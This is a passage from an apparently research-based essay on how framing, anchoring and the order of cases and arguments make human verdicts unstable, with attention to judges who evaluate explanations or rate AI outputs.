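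The kidney studies found similar rates. In Boerstler and colleagues' experiments, people departed from their usual answer 10–18% of the time on controversial pairs of patients, but only about 1% of the time on the uncontroversial pairs in the larger experiment. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) found rates of 6–20% among 404 people who completed at least three sessions. Both teams reshuffled the layout between repeats, so a small part of the inconsistency could come from presentation. Their figures also aren't directly comparable with a count of reversals between two answers. A person who gives their usual answer 86% of the time, independently on each occasion, will give two different answers on 24% of pairs of occasions (2 × 0.86 × 0.14).

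So V is often better understood as a probability than as a fixed verdict. Suppose a judge says yes with probability a under one presentation and b under another, and that memory plays no part. The chance of two different answers is then:

- a(1 − b) + b(1 − a) when the presentation changes
- 2a(1 − a) or 2b(1 − b) when the judge sees the same presentation twice.

The rate at which answers differ between presentations, minus the average rate at which they differ when each presentation is repeated, is exactly (a − b)², where a and b are the judge's probabilities of saying yes under the two presentations. A judge who says yes 80% of the time under both will give different answers 32% of the time whether or not the presentation changes, so the excess is zero. If the probabilities are 80% and 30%, answers differ 62% of the time across presentations and 37% of the time on average within one. The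 excess is 25 points, or 0.5 squared. This is smaller than the 50-point change in probability, so it shouldn't be read as the share of verdicts that changed because of the presentation. The advantage of this measure is that opposite shifts don't cancel out. If half the judges move towards yes and half towards no, the two group averages may be equal, but the excess will still be positive.

An experiment can measure this with four groups, who read version A twice, version B twice, A then B, or B then A. The delay between readings should be the same for every group. Subtracting Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's 14% from the 28% of students who reversed on the disease problem would be a mistake, because the questions, response scales and delays were all different.

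### When a shift in ratings changes a verdict

Many experiments report the average change in ratings, not how many verdicts changed. Suppose judges rate an action from 0 to 100, endorse it at 50 or above, and all rate it five points higher when the wording is friendlier. No verdict changes if their original ratings were 20, 30, 70 and 80, but every verdict changes if the original ratings were all between 45 and 49. The average shift is five points in both cases.

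McDonald (2021) pooled 146 experiments on framing and moral judgment, with 49,564 participants, and found an average effect of half a standard deviation in between-person designs. If ratings follow a bell curve and the threshold for endorsement is at the average, a shift of that size raises the share who endorse from 50% to 69%. If the threshold is two standard deviations above the average, the share rises only from about 2% to 7%. A reader who knows only the average effect can't tell which case applies.

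Closeness to the threshold also helps explain why people answer easy questions much more consistently. Keswani and colleagues used each participant's other choices to estimate how strongly they would favour one patient over the other, and found that answers were less stable when the two were estimated to be nearly equal. The same judges will therefore look more stable on a test made up of obvious cases than on one made up of dilemmas.

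A shift in ratings that flips no verdict can still matter, depending on what the ratings are for. Andow argues in *Reliable but not home free?* that even if people's moral intuitions are fairly stable, framing effects on their strength are a problem for philosophers who rely on them. Such effects are also a problem for a system trained on ratings. If a change of wording moves one action from 60 to 75 and leaves a better one at 70, both stay above the threshold, but the system now gets a higher reward for the worse action.

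## Framing and anchoring

How a frame works determines whether a fuller explanation would stop it from swaying a judge. Mentioning the 200 survivors should stop "400 people will die" from changing a verdict if the frame works by leaving them out, but may do little if it works by making people see the outcome as a loss. Anchoring raises a similar question, since an anchor might affect only the final estimate or might affect which evidence comes to mind.

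### Gains, losses and the value function

In prospect theory, the wording of the disease problem sets the reference point. "200 people will be saved" suggests a starting point at which all 600 die, while "400 people will die" suggests one at which everybody lives. People then value the outcomes as gains or losses from that point, with each further gain or loss counting for less.

In a 1992 version of the theory, Tversky and Kahneman put the value of gaining x at x^0.88 and the value of losing x at −2.25 × x^0.88. They had money in mind, so applying the formula to lives is only an illustration. With probabilities taken at face value, it gives:

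| Wording | Certain program | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200^0.88 = 106 | 1/3 × 600^0.88 = 93 |
| Deaths | −2.25 × 400^0.88 = −439 | 2/3 × (−2.25 × 600^0.88) = −418 |

The certain program has the higher value in the first row, and the gamble has the higher value in the second. This reversal comes entirely from the bend in the curve. If the exponent were 1, the two programs would have equal value under either wording. The factor of 2.25, which makes losses count for more than equal gains, doesn't affect the choice because it multiplies both options in the second row. Prospect theory also gives a two-in-three chance less weight than two-thirds, which makes the gamble in the second row even more attractive.

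Taken literally, the calculation predicts that everyone who reads the same wording will make the same choice. But 28% of Tversky and Kahneman's lives-saved group chose the gamble, so the theory needs an additional explanation for why people differ.

Some evidence for reference points involves no words. Marsh and Kacelnik (2002) trained starlings to expect either one food pellet or seven, then let them choose between a certain four pellets and an equal chance of two or six. All of these amounts are gains for a bird that expects one pellet and losses for a bird that expects seven. The starlings showed a framing effect like the one in humans. This suggests that expectations alone can produce the effect, though starlings may not be a good guide to how people read explanations.

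### "Some saved" and "none saved"

Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd, who developed fuzzy-trace theory, argue instead that people rely on the gist of a description, its simplest meaning, and mostly ignore the numbers. When the outcomes are lives saved, the certain program becomes "some people will be saved" and the gamble becomes "some people will be saved or nobody will". Saving some people is better than saving nobody, so people choose the certain program. When the outcomes are deaths, the choice is between "some people will die" and "some people will die or nobody will". People then choose the gamble because it offers a chance that nobody will die.

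Both theories predict the standard result, so researchers compare them by deleting parts of the gamble's description. *Risky choice framing with various problem descriptions* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2021) repeated an earlier experiment of this kind. DeKay's large experiment, which also tested full descriptions, included the same deletions in scenarios about a disease, a drought, a wildfire and an investment. The table shows how often people chose the gamble.

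| What the gamble's description mentions | Gains | Losses | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both outcomes (the standard problem) | 24% | 48% | +24 points |
| Only the chance that some are saved, or that some die | 37% | 30% | −7 points |
| Only the chance that nobody is saved, or that nobody dies | 11% | 82% | +71 points |

If people mentally fill in the missing outcome, the prospect-theory calculation doesn't change, and the framing effect should be about the same size in every row. The gist account fits the results better. Deleting the "nobody" outcome leaves "some" on both sides, so people have no reason to favour either option, and the usual effect disappears. Deleting the other outcome leaves a direct contrast between "some" and "nobody", and the effect triples.

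But the gist account has trouble explaining responses to full descriptions. When both options mention the people who live and the people who die, the comparisons cancel out, so there should be no framing effect. DeKay tried three versions of the account, and none predicted the ten-point gap that remained. The model that did predict it scores descriptions by how good or bad they sound, giving "400 people will die" −1 and "400 people will not be saved" −0.23. DeKay estimated the second score from the data, which makes the good fit weaker evidence for the model. However, with the same score, the model also outperformed the other versions of the gist and good-or-bad accounts on two earlier datasets.

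People may also differ in how they decide. Huizenga and colleagues (2023) wrote four accounts of framing as equations and tested them against one another. Most people's choices fitted a mixture of accounts.

### How large framing effects are

Researchers often report framing effects as d, the difference between two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. If preferences follow a bell curve and the cut-off for choosing an option lies midway between the two averages, a d of 0.6 means that 38% of one group and 62% of the other would choose it. A d of 0.2 means 46% and 54%.

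In 1998, Anton Kühberger pooled more than 100 studies of framing with about 30,000 participants and found an average effect size of d = 0.31. Pooled results can overstate an effect because journals are more likely to publish studies that find one. Steiger and Kühberger repeated and extended the analysis in 2018 with a correction for this bias, and the estimate unexpectedly rose to 0.52.

Large replications avoid the problem by reporting every result. In the Many Labs project (2014), laboratories ran the same experiments and pooled all their data, and the disease problem produced a d of 0.60. Im and Chen (2022) found an effect of similar size among more than 100,000 people in 49 countries. DeKay and colleagues (2022) varied the subject, numbers, probabilities and layout, and found an average gap of 26 percentage points. The effect is therefore real and widespread, but only about half the size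 of the 50-point gap Tversky and Kahneman originally found. A 26-point gap still means at least a quarter of people would reverse their choice.

The evidence is less clear for moral judgments in general. In *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021) found an average effect of d = 0.50, which fell to 0.22 after they corrected for publication bias. Their method plots each study's effect against its sample size. Small studies with weak effects were suspiciously rare, so the method added 93 imaginary ones to make the plot symmetrical. They also found a cluster of results right along the usual threshold for statistical significance, which would be very unlikely by chance.

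The correction may go too far, because most of these results come from a problem whose effect large replications have confirmed. Of the 243 effects that McDonald and colleagues compared by scenario, 116 came from the original disease problem, 91 from modified versions, and only 36 from other scenarios. Participants in the disease problem also say which program they favour, which isn't quite the same as saying which is right. So there is much less evidence about moral verdicts on other subjects than the 49,564 participants might suggest.

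The size of the effect also depends on the kind of frame. An explanation of a single action often uses attribute framing, which describes one feature of the action in a good or bad light, such as a 90% survival rate or a 10% death rate. Piñon and Gambara's *A meta-analytic review of framming effect* pooled 51 studies published between 1997 and 2003 and found a d of 0.26 for attribute framing, 0.44 for choices between risky options, and 0.44 for goal framing, which stresses either the benefits of doing something or the costs of not doing it. Reviews by O'Keefe and Jensen in 2008 and 2009 did not support the goal-framing figure and put the effect of such messages on persuasion at about 0.10.

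### How a number pulls an estimate

In the wheel-of-fortune experiment, people first said whether the African share of United Nations members was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then estimated the share themselves. The two wheel numbers, which served as anchors, were 55 points apart, and the median estimates were 20 points apart, or 36% of that gap.

Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from the anchor and adjust, but stop too soon. Suppose someone considers any share between 25% and 45% plausible. If they start from 65%, they move down and stop at 45%, the first plausible value they reach, and if they start from 10%, they move up and stop at 25%. Their answers differ even though their beliefs are the same in both cases.

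If the insufficient adjustment model is right, people who have less time to adjust should end up closer to the anchor. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues tested this in four studies with 898 participants in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* and could not confirm it. But *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* found, in an experiment with 1,968 people, that anchoring grew stronger when participants had to keep something else in mind. That fits the idea that moving away from an anchor takes effort, although mental effort may matter for other reasons.

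The main alternative is selective recall. To decide whether the share is above or below 65%, a person imagines that it is 65% and thinks of facts that would fit, such as all the African countries they can name. Those facts are still in mind when they make their own estimate. Someone asked about 10% thinks instead of the many members in Europe, Asia and the Americas. On this account, the anchor changes which facts people consider as well as where they start.

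### Prison sentences and dice

Lawyers and judges are useful groups in which to test anchoring because they have relevant training and must justify their decisions. The chapter *Anchoring effect* describes a study in which a prosecutor's sentencing demand influenced trial judges with an average of more than 15 years' experience. This is not clearly an error, since the demand may be evidence of how serious the case is.

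*Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006) ruled out that excuse. Legal professionals considered a criminal case after seeing a sentencing demand that came from an irrelevant source or that they knew was random. In one experiment, which Kahneman describes in *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, they considered a shoplifting case after producing the number themselves by throwing dice, which the researchers had loaded to always come up 3 or 9. Those who threw a 3 gave an average sentence of about five months, and those who threw a 9 gave about eight, so the difference between the sentences was about half the difference between the numbers thrown.

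In a further experiment in *Playing dice with criminal sentences*, incriminating arguments came to mind more easily after a high sentencing demand than after a low one, as selective recall predicts. This makes anchoring hard to detect by asking judges for their reasons. An anchored judge may give reasons that are all true and relevant but fail to think of others, and checking the stated reasons won't reveal those omissions.

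### How reliable anchoring is

*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* pools 2,601 results and finds an average effect of 0.825 standard deviations, which is larger than is usual for framing. The effect remains large after corrections for publication bias. But it is weaker, and sometimes absent, when the anchor is random, when it measures something other than what people are estimating, or when people happen to see it without comparing it with anything.

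These exceptions matter because a random number is the clearest case of a difference in presentation alone. Much of the average effect may come from numbers that people could reasonably take as hints. *Anchoring in Economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, 2020) found a similar pattern in 53 studies of the prices that people would pay or accept. The overall effect was moderate and smaller than early studies had reported, and it was larger when the anchors were not random.

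Anchoring also occurs outside the laboratory. *Anchoring in Payment* reports 16 field studies in which 21,997 people could pay whatever they liked for a product. Suggested amounts influenced what they paid, and low suggestions had more influence than high ones. The effect of changing a suggestion depended less on the size of the change than on how many people's usual payments fell between the two amounts. If most customers pay between $1 and $5, for example, changing the suggestion from $1 to $5 should have more effect than changing it from $20 to $40.

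Standardised effect sizes can mislead readers about how far estimates move. *Is anchoring a reliable cognitive bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares a large replication with the original experiment. The replication reported a larger effect size, but the raw shift in people's estimates was smaller in every case. The two teams used different designs and calculated the effect differently. The raw shift, in months or dollars, is the useful figure for a court or a hospital.

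### Thinking harder and giving reasons

LeBoeuf and Shafir tested whether framing mostly affects people who aren't paying attention. In this study, separate from the one in which students saw both wordings, they gave 365 Princeton undergraduates up to seven problems, each in only one wording, and asked half of the students to explain their choices briefly. All seven problems showed a framing effect. In the disease problem, 28% gambled when the outcomes were described as lives saved and 68% when they were described as deaths. The effect was even stronger for Schelling's tax question, which is about treating rich and poor families differently.

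Asking for reasons significantly changed the framing effect in only one problem, a choice between surgery and radiation for cancer, where it strengthened the effect. As in the other study, students who enjoyed effortful thinking were no less susceptible to framing. *Cognitive Style and Frame Susceptibility in Decision-Making* similarly reports that, in two online experiments, the frame mattered but measures of reflective thinking predicted little.

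Earlier studies had been more encouraging, but LeBoeuf and Shafir found weaknesses in them. Sieck and Yates (1997) reduced the framing effect by having people think about the disease problem for 50 minutes before choosing. Even then an 18-point gap remained, and the long delay may have made the original wording less vivid. In a 1993 experiment by Takemura, people who had to justify their choices gambled 54% of the time in the gain version and 81% in the loss version. Takemura did not count this as a framing effect because most people gambled either way. LeBoeuf and Shafir disagreed, and they are surely right when it comes to endorsement after an explanation, since at least 27% of people would have chosen differently under the other wording.

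Paying people for correct answers does little to reduce anchoring. In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues offered 1,236 students in Nairobi no payment, ordinary payments or very high payments for correct answers on tasks that included an anchoring problem. Very high payments made the students take 40% longer but barely improved their answers. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* links incentives to weaker anchoring, but it compares studies that may differ in many other ways. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* tested incentives experimentally and found little or no effect. In both of the last two papers, interventions designed to counter anchoring did reduce it.

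This pattern makes sense if people put their effort into the problem as presented. Someone who thinks hard about 400 deaths will probably think of more reasons to avoid 400 deaths. They need a prompt to consider the other description, and asking them for reasons doesn't give them one.

### Seeing both wordings

Showing people both wordings does give them that prompt. In *True and Pseudo Framing Effects*, Frisch (1989) had 31 psychology students answer nine pairs of problems, with the two versions of each pair kept apart. The students then saw each pair together and said whether the two versions should be treated alike.

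On the disease problem, 65% of the students (about 20) had responded differently to the two versions, but only 10% (three) said that the versions should be treated differently. Even if all three were among the 20, the other 17 (85%) had given different answers to versions that they thought deserved the same one. This share was lower in Frisch's two later experiments, and just under half in one of them. Most people who are swayed by the disease problem may well regard their differing answers as a mistake, but the results vary too much to say how large that majority is, or whether there is always a majority.

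The 65% figure may also include small, random changes, because students answered on a scale from 1 to 10. In a problem about paying for petrol by cash or card, 23% responded differently, although the averages were nearly equal and nobody thought the versions should be treated differently. On the disease problem, the average shifted from 4.4 to 6.4, towards the gamble, so random changes can't be the whole explanation.

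For other pairs, people sometimes stood by their different answers. Students estimated how often they would play tennis over six months with a painful elbow. The average was about 10 times if they had paid $300 to join a club and about six if they had not. Roughly three-quarters thought the payment should make a difference, although economists usually say that money already spent should not. Frisch calls such cases pseudo framing effects because people think the difference between the versions matters. The versions also differ in their facts, not just in how they describe them.

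When people agree that two versions should be treated alike, they still have to decide which answer to keep. Frisch raised this question and left it for later research. They can't decide by consistency alone, because two students who read the versions in opposite orders and each stick to their first answer can end up with opposite views of the disease programs.

### From short problems to full explanations

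Almost all of this evidence on framing comes from problems a few sentences long about imaginary situations. Very few framing experiments include an explanation nearly as detailed as the kind Christiano had in mind.

Experiments that add even a little information usually find smaller framing effects. In a 2001 experiment by James Druckman, the effect disappeared when the certain option read "200 people will be saved and 400 people will die". This wording combines both frames, so an explainer can sometimes avoid choosing between them. DeKay found the ten-point gap with complete descriptions that each used only one frame. Framing also had less effect when Jou and colleagues (1996) used longer scenarios with a causal explanation that helped readers work out the missing outcomes. None of these experiments gave people a case for one program, a case against it and time to question both.

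There is slightly better evidence that anchoring survives extra information, since the legal professionals had a criminal case to consider and the customers were spending their own money. But knowing the facts of a case is different from hearing someone explain which sentence would be right and why. If an anchor works through selective recall, by bringing one side's evidence to mind, an explanation that sets out the other side's evidence should weaken it. However, the explainer would have to want the judge to hear both sides, and Christiano's proposal assumes explainers who don't want this.

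## The order of cases and arguments

An explainer who gives both sides still has to put one first. In English criminal trials, the defence may speak last before the verdict. In US federal trials, the prosecution argues, the defence replies, and the prosecution gets a final rebuttal. If speaking last helps, the same evidence could lead to an acquittal in England and a conviction in the US.

Every explanation presents its evidence, such as a patient's test results, in some order, and puts the arguments for a verdict before or after the arguments against it. A judge can hear all of this before giving a single verdict, so the order should normally make no difference. But the order of cases might reasonably make a difference, because someone who rates many actions gives a separate verdict on each and can apply what they learn from one case to the next.

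### Why order drops out of Bayesian updating

Someone who follows Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, reaches the same conclusion whatever order the evidence comes in. Suppose a doctor thinks a patient is as likely as not to have an infection, which means odds of 1 to 1. One test result is four times as likely if the patient is infected, and another is four times as likely if the patient isn't. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by 4 for one result and by 1/4 for the other. The doctor's estimate moves from 50% to either 80% or 20%, depending on which result comes first, and returns to 50% after the second.

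White, Pothos and Jarrett (2020), in *The cost of asking*, give the general reason, which is that the probability of two things both being true is the same whichever one the calculation starts from:

P(A) × P(B | A) = P(A and B) = P(B) × P(A | B).

Order does matter to someone who gives too little weight to their earlier conclusions. *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating* models people who do this each time they learn something new. If the doctor's odds of 4 to 1 shrink to about 3 to 1 before the second result arrives, the final estimate is 43%. In the reverse order, it is 57%. The later result has more influence because its weight hasn't been reduced. In this model, giving too much or too little weight to the new evidence doesn't make order matter.

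### The belief-adjustment model

The best-known psychological account of order effects is the belief-adjustment model, which Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn published in 1992. It treats a belief as a number S between 0 and 1, which each new argument pushes up or down. In one version, an argument has a strength s between −1 and +1, and the size of the push also depends on how much room is left in that direction:

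- An argument in favour: new S = S + (1 − S) × s
- An argument against: new S = S + S × s, where s is negative.

The full model also has two sensitivity settings, one for favourable and one for unfavourable information, which can reduce how much each argument changes a judge's belief. The equations above assume full sensitivity. Suppose a judge starts at 0.5 and hears two arguments, one of strength +0.6 and one of −0.6.

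| Order | After the first argument | After the second argument |
|---|---|---|
| For, then against | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 | 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.32 |
| Against, then for | 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.2 | 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68 |

If the judge endorses any claim they believe to a degree above 0.5, this is a reversal. The last argument has the larger effect because the first one leaves it more room to change the belief. The same objection lowers a belief of 0.8 more than a belief of 0.5.

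The size of the gap follows a simple rule. If the argument in favour has strength p and the argument against has strength −q, the two orders end at:

- For, then against: (1 − q) × [S + (1 − S) × p]
- Against, then for: S × (1 − q) + [1 − S × (1 − q)] × p.

The second minus the first is p × q, which doesn't depend on the starting belief. Two arguments of strength 0.6 produce a gap of 0.36, while two of strength 0.2 produce a gap of 0.04. If the model is right, order matters most when both sides have a strong case, which is also when a judge most needs an explanation.

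When both arguments are on the same side, order has no effect, because each argument in favour closes a fixed fraction of the remaining distance to 1. Ibrahim and Shehata (1993), in *INFORMATION SEQUENCE, RESPONSE MODE AND ASSET VALUATION JUDGMENT*, describe the same pair of predictions and suggest that they could matter for financial decisions.

Hogarth and Einhorn's model has a second version for tasks in which people estimate a quantity. In this version, each new item moves the belief towards the value that item suggests. If someone's belief is at 0.8 and the next item suggests 0.6, the belief falls, even though both numbers are above the midpoint. An explainer could therefore weaken a good case by adding a mediocre argument at the end.

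The model's predictions also depend on when people have to answer. When the task is short and simple, people who update after every item should favour the last one, while those who answer only at the end should favour the first, because they start from it and make a single adjustment for everything else. In complex tasks, Hogarth and Einhorn expected people to favour the last item in both cases. They thought holding everything in mind until the end is too demanding, so people update as they go even when nobody asks them to.

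### Tests with auditors and jurors

Auditors were an early application of the model, since they collect evidence piece by piece and keep revising their view of a company's accounts. *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990) set out what the model implies for them. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) tested the model's predictions for mixed evidence. The last item had more influence, and the effect was larger when the items were further apart in value, as the model predicts. Training meant to help people understand the task didn't remove the effect.

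Research on legal decisions is less consistent. *Speak Last and Step-by-Step* (Qiao and Lagnado, 2025) reviews studies from the 1980s in which mock jurors favoured the side they heard first, and a larger number of studies, starting in 1959, in which they favoured the side they heard last. Qiao and Lagnado suspected that the results differed partly because jurors gave running judgments in some studies and a single judgment in others.

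In one experiment, 159 people read a summary of a criminal case loosely based on that of Sally Clark, with four pieces of evidence for the prosecution and four for the defence. Some of them judged the probability of guilt after every piece. Their final estimates averaged 67% when the prosecution came last and 48% when the defence did, and their verdicts of guilty or not guilty also depended on the order. Others read each side's evidence as a block and gave a judgment after each block, and order made no significant difference for them.

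In a second experiment, 93 people judged the first side's evidence piece by piece and the second side's as a block. The final averages were 61% with the prosecution last and 55% with the defence last, a difference that could be chance. Qiao and Lagnado conclude that speaking last helps only when people evaluate the last side's evidence one piece at a time. This contradicts Hogarth and Einhorn's prediction for complex tasks, although Qiao and Lagnado note that eight pieces of evidence may have been too few to overload anyone. The groups that showed no effect also had only about 40 to 50 people each, too few to rule out a modest effect.

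Qiao and Lagnado suggest that people who judge evidence as a block try to fit it into a coherent story. This idea comes from Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie's research on jurors, which found that such people decided differently when evidence followed the sequence of events than when it was grouped by legal issue. An explainer who argues one side could therefore gain by telling that side as a story and breaking up the other side's story.

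People can weigh evidence poorly even when its order doesn't affect them. Participants also estimated how likely each piece of evidence would be if the defendant were guilty and if she were innocent, and Qiao and Lagnado used these estimates to calculate the probability of guilt under Bayes' rule. People who read the evidence in blocks, with the defence last, put the probability of guilt at 50% on average, but their own estimates implied 63%. Those who judged piece by piece stayed close to Bayes' rule at each step, yet order affected only this group. Perhaps the order changed how strong each piece seemed, or small departures from the rule added up over eight steps.

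### Push and Switch

The best evidence on the order of cases comes from the trolley problem. In one case, Switch, a runaway boxcar is heading for five people, and someone can divert it onto a sidetrack where it will kill one person instead. In another, Push, the only way to save the five is to push someone into the boxcar's path. Many people accept diverting the boxcar but not pushing the person.

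Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, gave pairs of cases like these to professional philosophers and two comparison groups. Participants who saw Push first tended to condemn it and then condemn Switch as well. Those who saw Switch first tended to accept it but still condemn Push. Schwitzgebel (2011), in *The Instability of Philosophers' Judgments about Hypothetical Moral Scenarios*, reports that 54% of the philosophers rated the two cases alike in one order and 73% in the other. Among philosophers with PhDs who knew ethics well, the figures were 50% and 75%.

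Order mattered within other pairs too. One pair compared a drunk driver who hits a tree with one who hits a girl, and another compared snatching a drowning person's life vest with failing to offer one. Across all the pairs, order effects were about as large for philosophers as for everyone else.

At the end of the questionnaire, participants considered the doctrine of the double effect, which holds that using someone's death as a means to a good end is worse than causing the death as a side effect. The doctrine would explain why pushing is worse than diverting. According to Schwitzgebel's *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (2012), 62% of philosophers endorsed it if they had seen Switch before Push, and 46% if they had seen Push first. When the order of a second pair of cases influenced responses in the same direction, the figures were 70% and 28%. Schwitzgebel interpreted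 this to mean that many philosophers had let the order determine their verdicts on the cases and then chosen a principle to fit.

### The 2015 study

The philosophers in the first study might have answered carelessly or never settled their views. Schwitzgebel and Cushman designed their 2015 follow-up, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, to give expertise and careful thought a better chance to make a difference. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them PhDs, and 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects.

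Half of the participants were in a reflection condition, in which they were asked to consider arguments on both sides, variants of each case and different ways of describing it. They also had to wait at least 15 seconds after reading a case before answering. They spent about twice as long on the trolley cases as the other participants did, with a median of 98 seconds on the first case compared with 49.

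Everyone rated Switch and either Push or Drop on a scale from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). In Drop, someone pulls a lever to drop a person into the boxcar's path. The table shows how many people gave both cases the same rating.

| Cases and respondents | Switch first | Switch second |
|---|---|---|
| Push and Switch, all respondents | 24% | 45% |
| Drop and Switch, all respondents | 46% | 70% |
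| Either pair, philosophy professors specialising in ethics | 26% | 56% |
| Either pair, all other philosophers | 42% | 52% |

By the method for comparing two groups, the 21-point gap in the first row means that, for at least a fifth of respondents, order determined whether they treated Push and Switch alike. Most of the change was in ratings of Switch, which averaged 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second. Since 4 means "neither good nor bad", the average moved from mildly good to very slightly bad.

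*Order effects in moral judgment* (2012) argued that order affects judgments of an action only if people normally accept it and it comes straight after one they normally reject. The 2015 results fit this only roughly, because people also judged Push and Drop a little less harshly after seeing Switch. Order effects may not require strong feelings about killing, since *Sacrificing objects instead of persons* (Mihailov, Hannikainen and Wiegmann, 2023) reports them in dilemmas with no human victims.

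Philosophers were not measurably less susceptible to order than other academics, though the comparison was large enough to detect even a small difference. Reflection made people less likely to rate the cases alike (39%, versus 54% without it), but it didn't measurably reduce the effect of order. The ethics specialists seem to have been more susceptible than other philosophers, but there were only 99 of them, so the difference could be due to chance.

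The study also included two problems modelled on the disease problem, one worded in terms of lives saved and the other in terms of deaths. On the problem they saw first, 79% of philosophers chose the risky program when it was worded in terms of deaths and 32% when it was worded in terms of lives saved. The figures for other academics were 83% and 43%. So at least 47% of the philosophers would have chosen differently under the other wording, which is close to Tversky and Kahneman's original result. Here too, neither expertise nor reflection measurably reduced the effect.

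On the second problem, which had the opposite wording, choices were closer to an even split. Schwitzgebel and Cushman take this as evidence against the theory that people read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200", because if they did, the wording should have had the same effect in either position. The more even split could also have arisen because people remembered their first answer and tried to be consistent.

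In the study, 40% of philosophers said they already had a stable opinion about the trolley problem and the doctrine of the double effect, and 20% claimed expertise on them. Order affected both groups about as much as it affected other philosophers, although the groups were small enough that the study could have missed a slightly weaker effect on them.

The 16-point effect of order on philosophers' endorsement of the doctrine of the double effect, found in 2012, did not replicate. This time, 59% endorsed the doctrine after seeing Switch first and 62% after seeing it second, a small difference in the opposite direction. The margin of error excludes an effect as large as the original, at least under the new conditions, in which the disease-style problems came between the trolley cases and the question about the doctrine, and half of the participants were instructed to reflect. Only 66 philosophers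 answered under conditions close to the original ones, too few to show whether the effect occurs there. The evidence that order affects verdicts on particular cases is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it affects which principles philosophers endorse.

The reflection condition was also a limited test of Christiano's proposal. Participants thought for a minute or two without hearing anyone's arguments, whereas Christiano imagined trials lasting hours, with experts pointing out what the judge had missed. The results show that expertise and a short pause don't protect people from order effects, but they don't show whether a long two-sided explanation would.

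### When changing one's mind is reasonable

The philosophers Zachary Horne and Jonathan Livengood object that many of these results may show learning. Someone who rates Switch after Push has seen one more case than someone who rates it first, and may have learned something relevant from it. For example, Push makes it hard to ignore the person who dies, and a rater might then notice that diverting the boxcar also kills someone who had been in no danger. A harsher rating of Switch would then be a considered response to that reason. Horne and Livengood reserve the term "genuine ordering effects" for differences that remain once everyone has seen all the cases.

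Schwitzgebel replies that professional philosophers are unlikely to have learned anything from briefly seeing cases they already knew. The 2015 data support him, because 77% of the philosophers were familiar with the trolley problem and the doctrine, and order affected them no less than the others. A defender of the learning account could say that Push reminded them of a reason they knew but didn't have in mind. That may be true, but it is still a problem for anyone relying on their verdicts, because it means experts can overlook a familiar reason when they judge a case by itself.

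Schwitzgebel also points out that the question about the double effect came after all the cases, so it measured a genuine ordering effect even by Horne and Livengood's definition. But the effect on that question failed to replicate. A better test would let people revise all their ratings after seeing both cases. If the groups that saw the cases in different orders then agreed, order would matter only when people have to give a final rating for each case before seeing the next, as people who rate AI outputs often do.

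Horne and Livengood add that perception is subject to order effects too, yet nobody concludes that people should stop trusting their eyes. Schwitzgebel agrees but says the problem depends on how large and common the effects are. In his experiments with Cushman, order typically changed the answers of 10% to 20% of people. One such effect might be tolerable, but someone who builds an argument on several moral judgments in a row takes that risk with each one.

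The learning account has a formal version for survey questions. In a Gallup poll that White and colleagues describe, 50% of people called Bill Clinton honest when asked about him first, and 57% did when asked about Al Gore first. For Gore, the figures were 68% when he came first and 60% when he came second. *Order Effects in Bayesian Updates* (2021) shows that such effects can arise in people who follow Bayes' rule if they believe the answers to the two questions are correlated. Someone who thinks that running mates tend to be alike can treat a conclusion about Clinton as evidence about Gore. This is consistent with the result that order makes no difference in the end, because the poll records the first answer before the person has considered both questions. Once they have considered both, their beliefs about the two men should be the same in either order.

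Regina Rini, another philosopher, was puzzled that experts showed order effects at all. If someone asked Peter Singer whether it is consistent to save a drowning child and give nothing to the distant poor, he wouldn't need to work out an answer, because he has defended the same one for decades. Rini suggested that the philosophers who shifted were mainly those without a settled view, who had to form a judgment on the spot. Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked about stability in their 2015 study partly to test this idea, and philosophers who claimed stable opinions shifted as much as the others. Rini replied that professionals may not like to admit to an "unstable" opinion, so their answers may not be a very good guide to who has a settled view. Schwitzgebel and Cushman themselves doubt that the order of the cases would change the minds of the leading authors on the trolley problem.

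Later research on philosophers has concentrated on framing. In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021), Horvath and Wiegmann tested moral philosophers and laypeople on five effects, always in the same order. Overall, the manipulations influenced both groups. The effect was somewhat smaller among philosophers, but the difference was not significant. A version of the disease problem produced the largest effect, which was also the only one that was significant among philosophers by the usual standard.

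Philosophers did better than laypeople on one scenario, in which a man could divert a shark from five swimmers towards a fisherman. Laypeople were more likely to agree that he should when the sentence mentioned saving the five than when it mentioned killing the fisherman, while philosophers showed no significant difference. In reply to a reader's comment, the researchers accepted that this result would not remain significant after a correction for testing five effects. They think expertise might help with some effects and not others, and that only experiments can show which.

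### Verdicts and explanations that stick

Giving an early verdict can influence a later one. White and colleagues showed people pairs of stimuli, one positive and one negative, such as a trustworthy and an untrustworthy face. The same people sometimes rated both and sometimes looked at the first but rated only the second. Rating the first made their ratings of the second more extreme, so a negative stimulus seemed worse after they had rated a positive one than after they had only seen it. The team later found the same pattern in four experiments with 868 people, using a workplace opinion survey. The items came in the same order whether or not people rated the first, so the difference came from the extra rating. An experimenter who collects running scores during a debate may therefore change the final score.

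A verdict can also change how people see the arguments that led to it. White and colleagues cite an experiment by Keith Holyoak and Dan Simon (1999) that used a complex hypothetical legal case. People's evaluations of the arguments shifted to fit the verdict they had reached. Someone who makes up their mind halfway through an explanation may then find the remaining arguments weaker or stronger than if they had waited.

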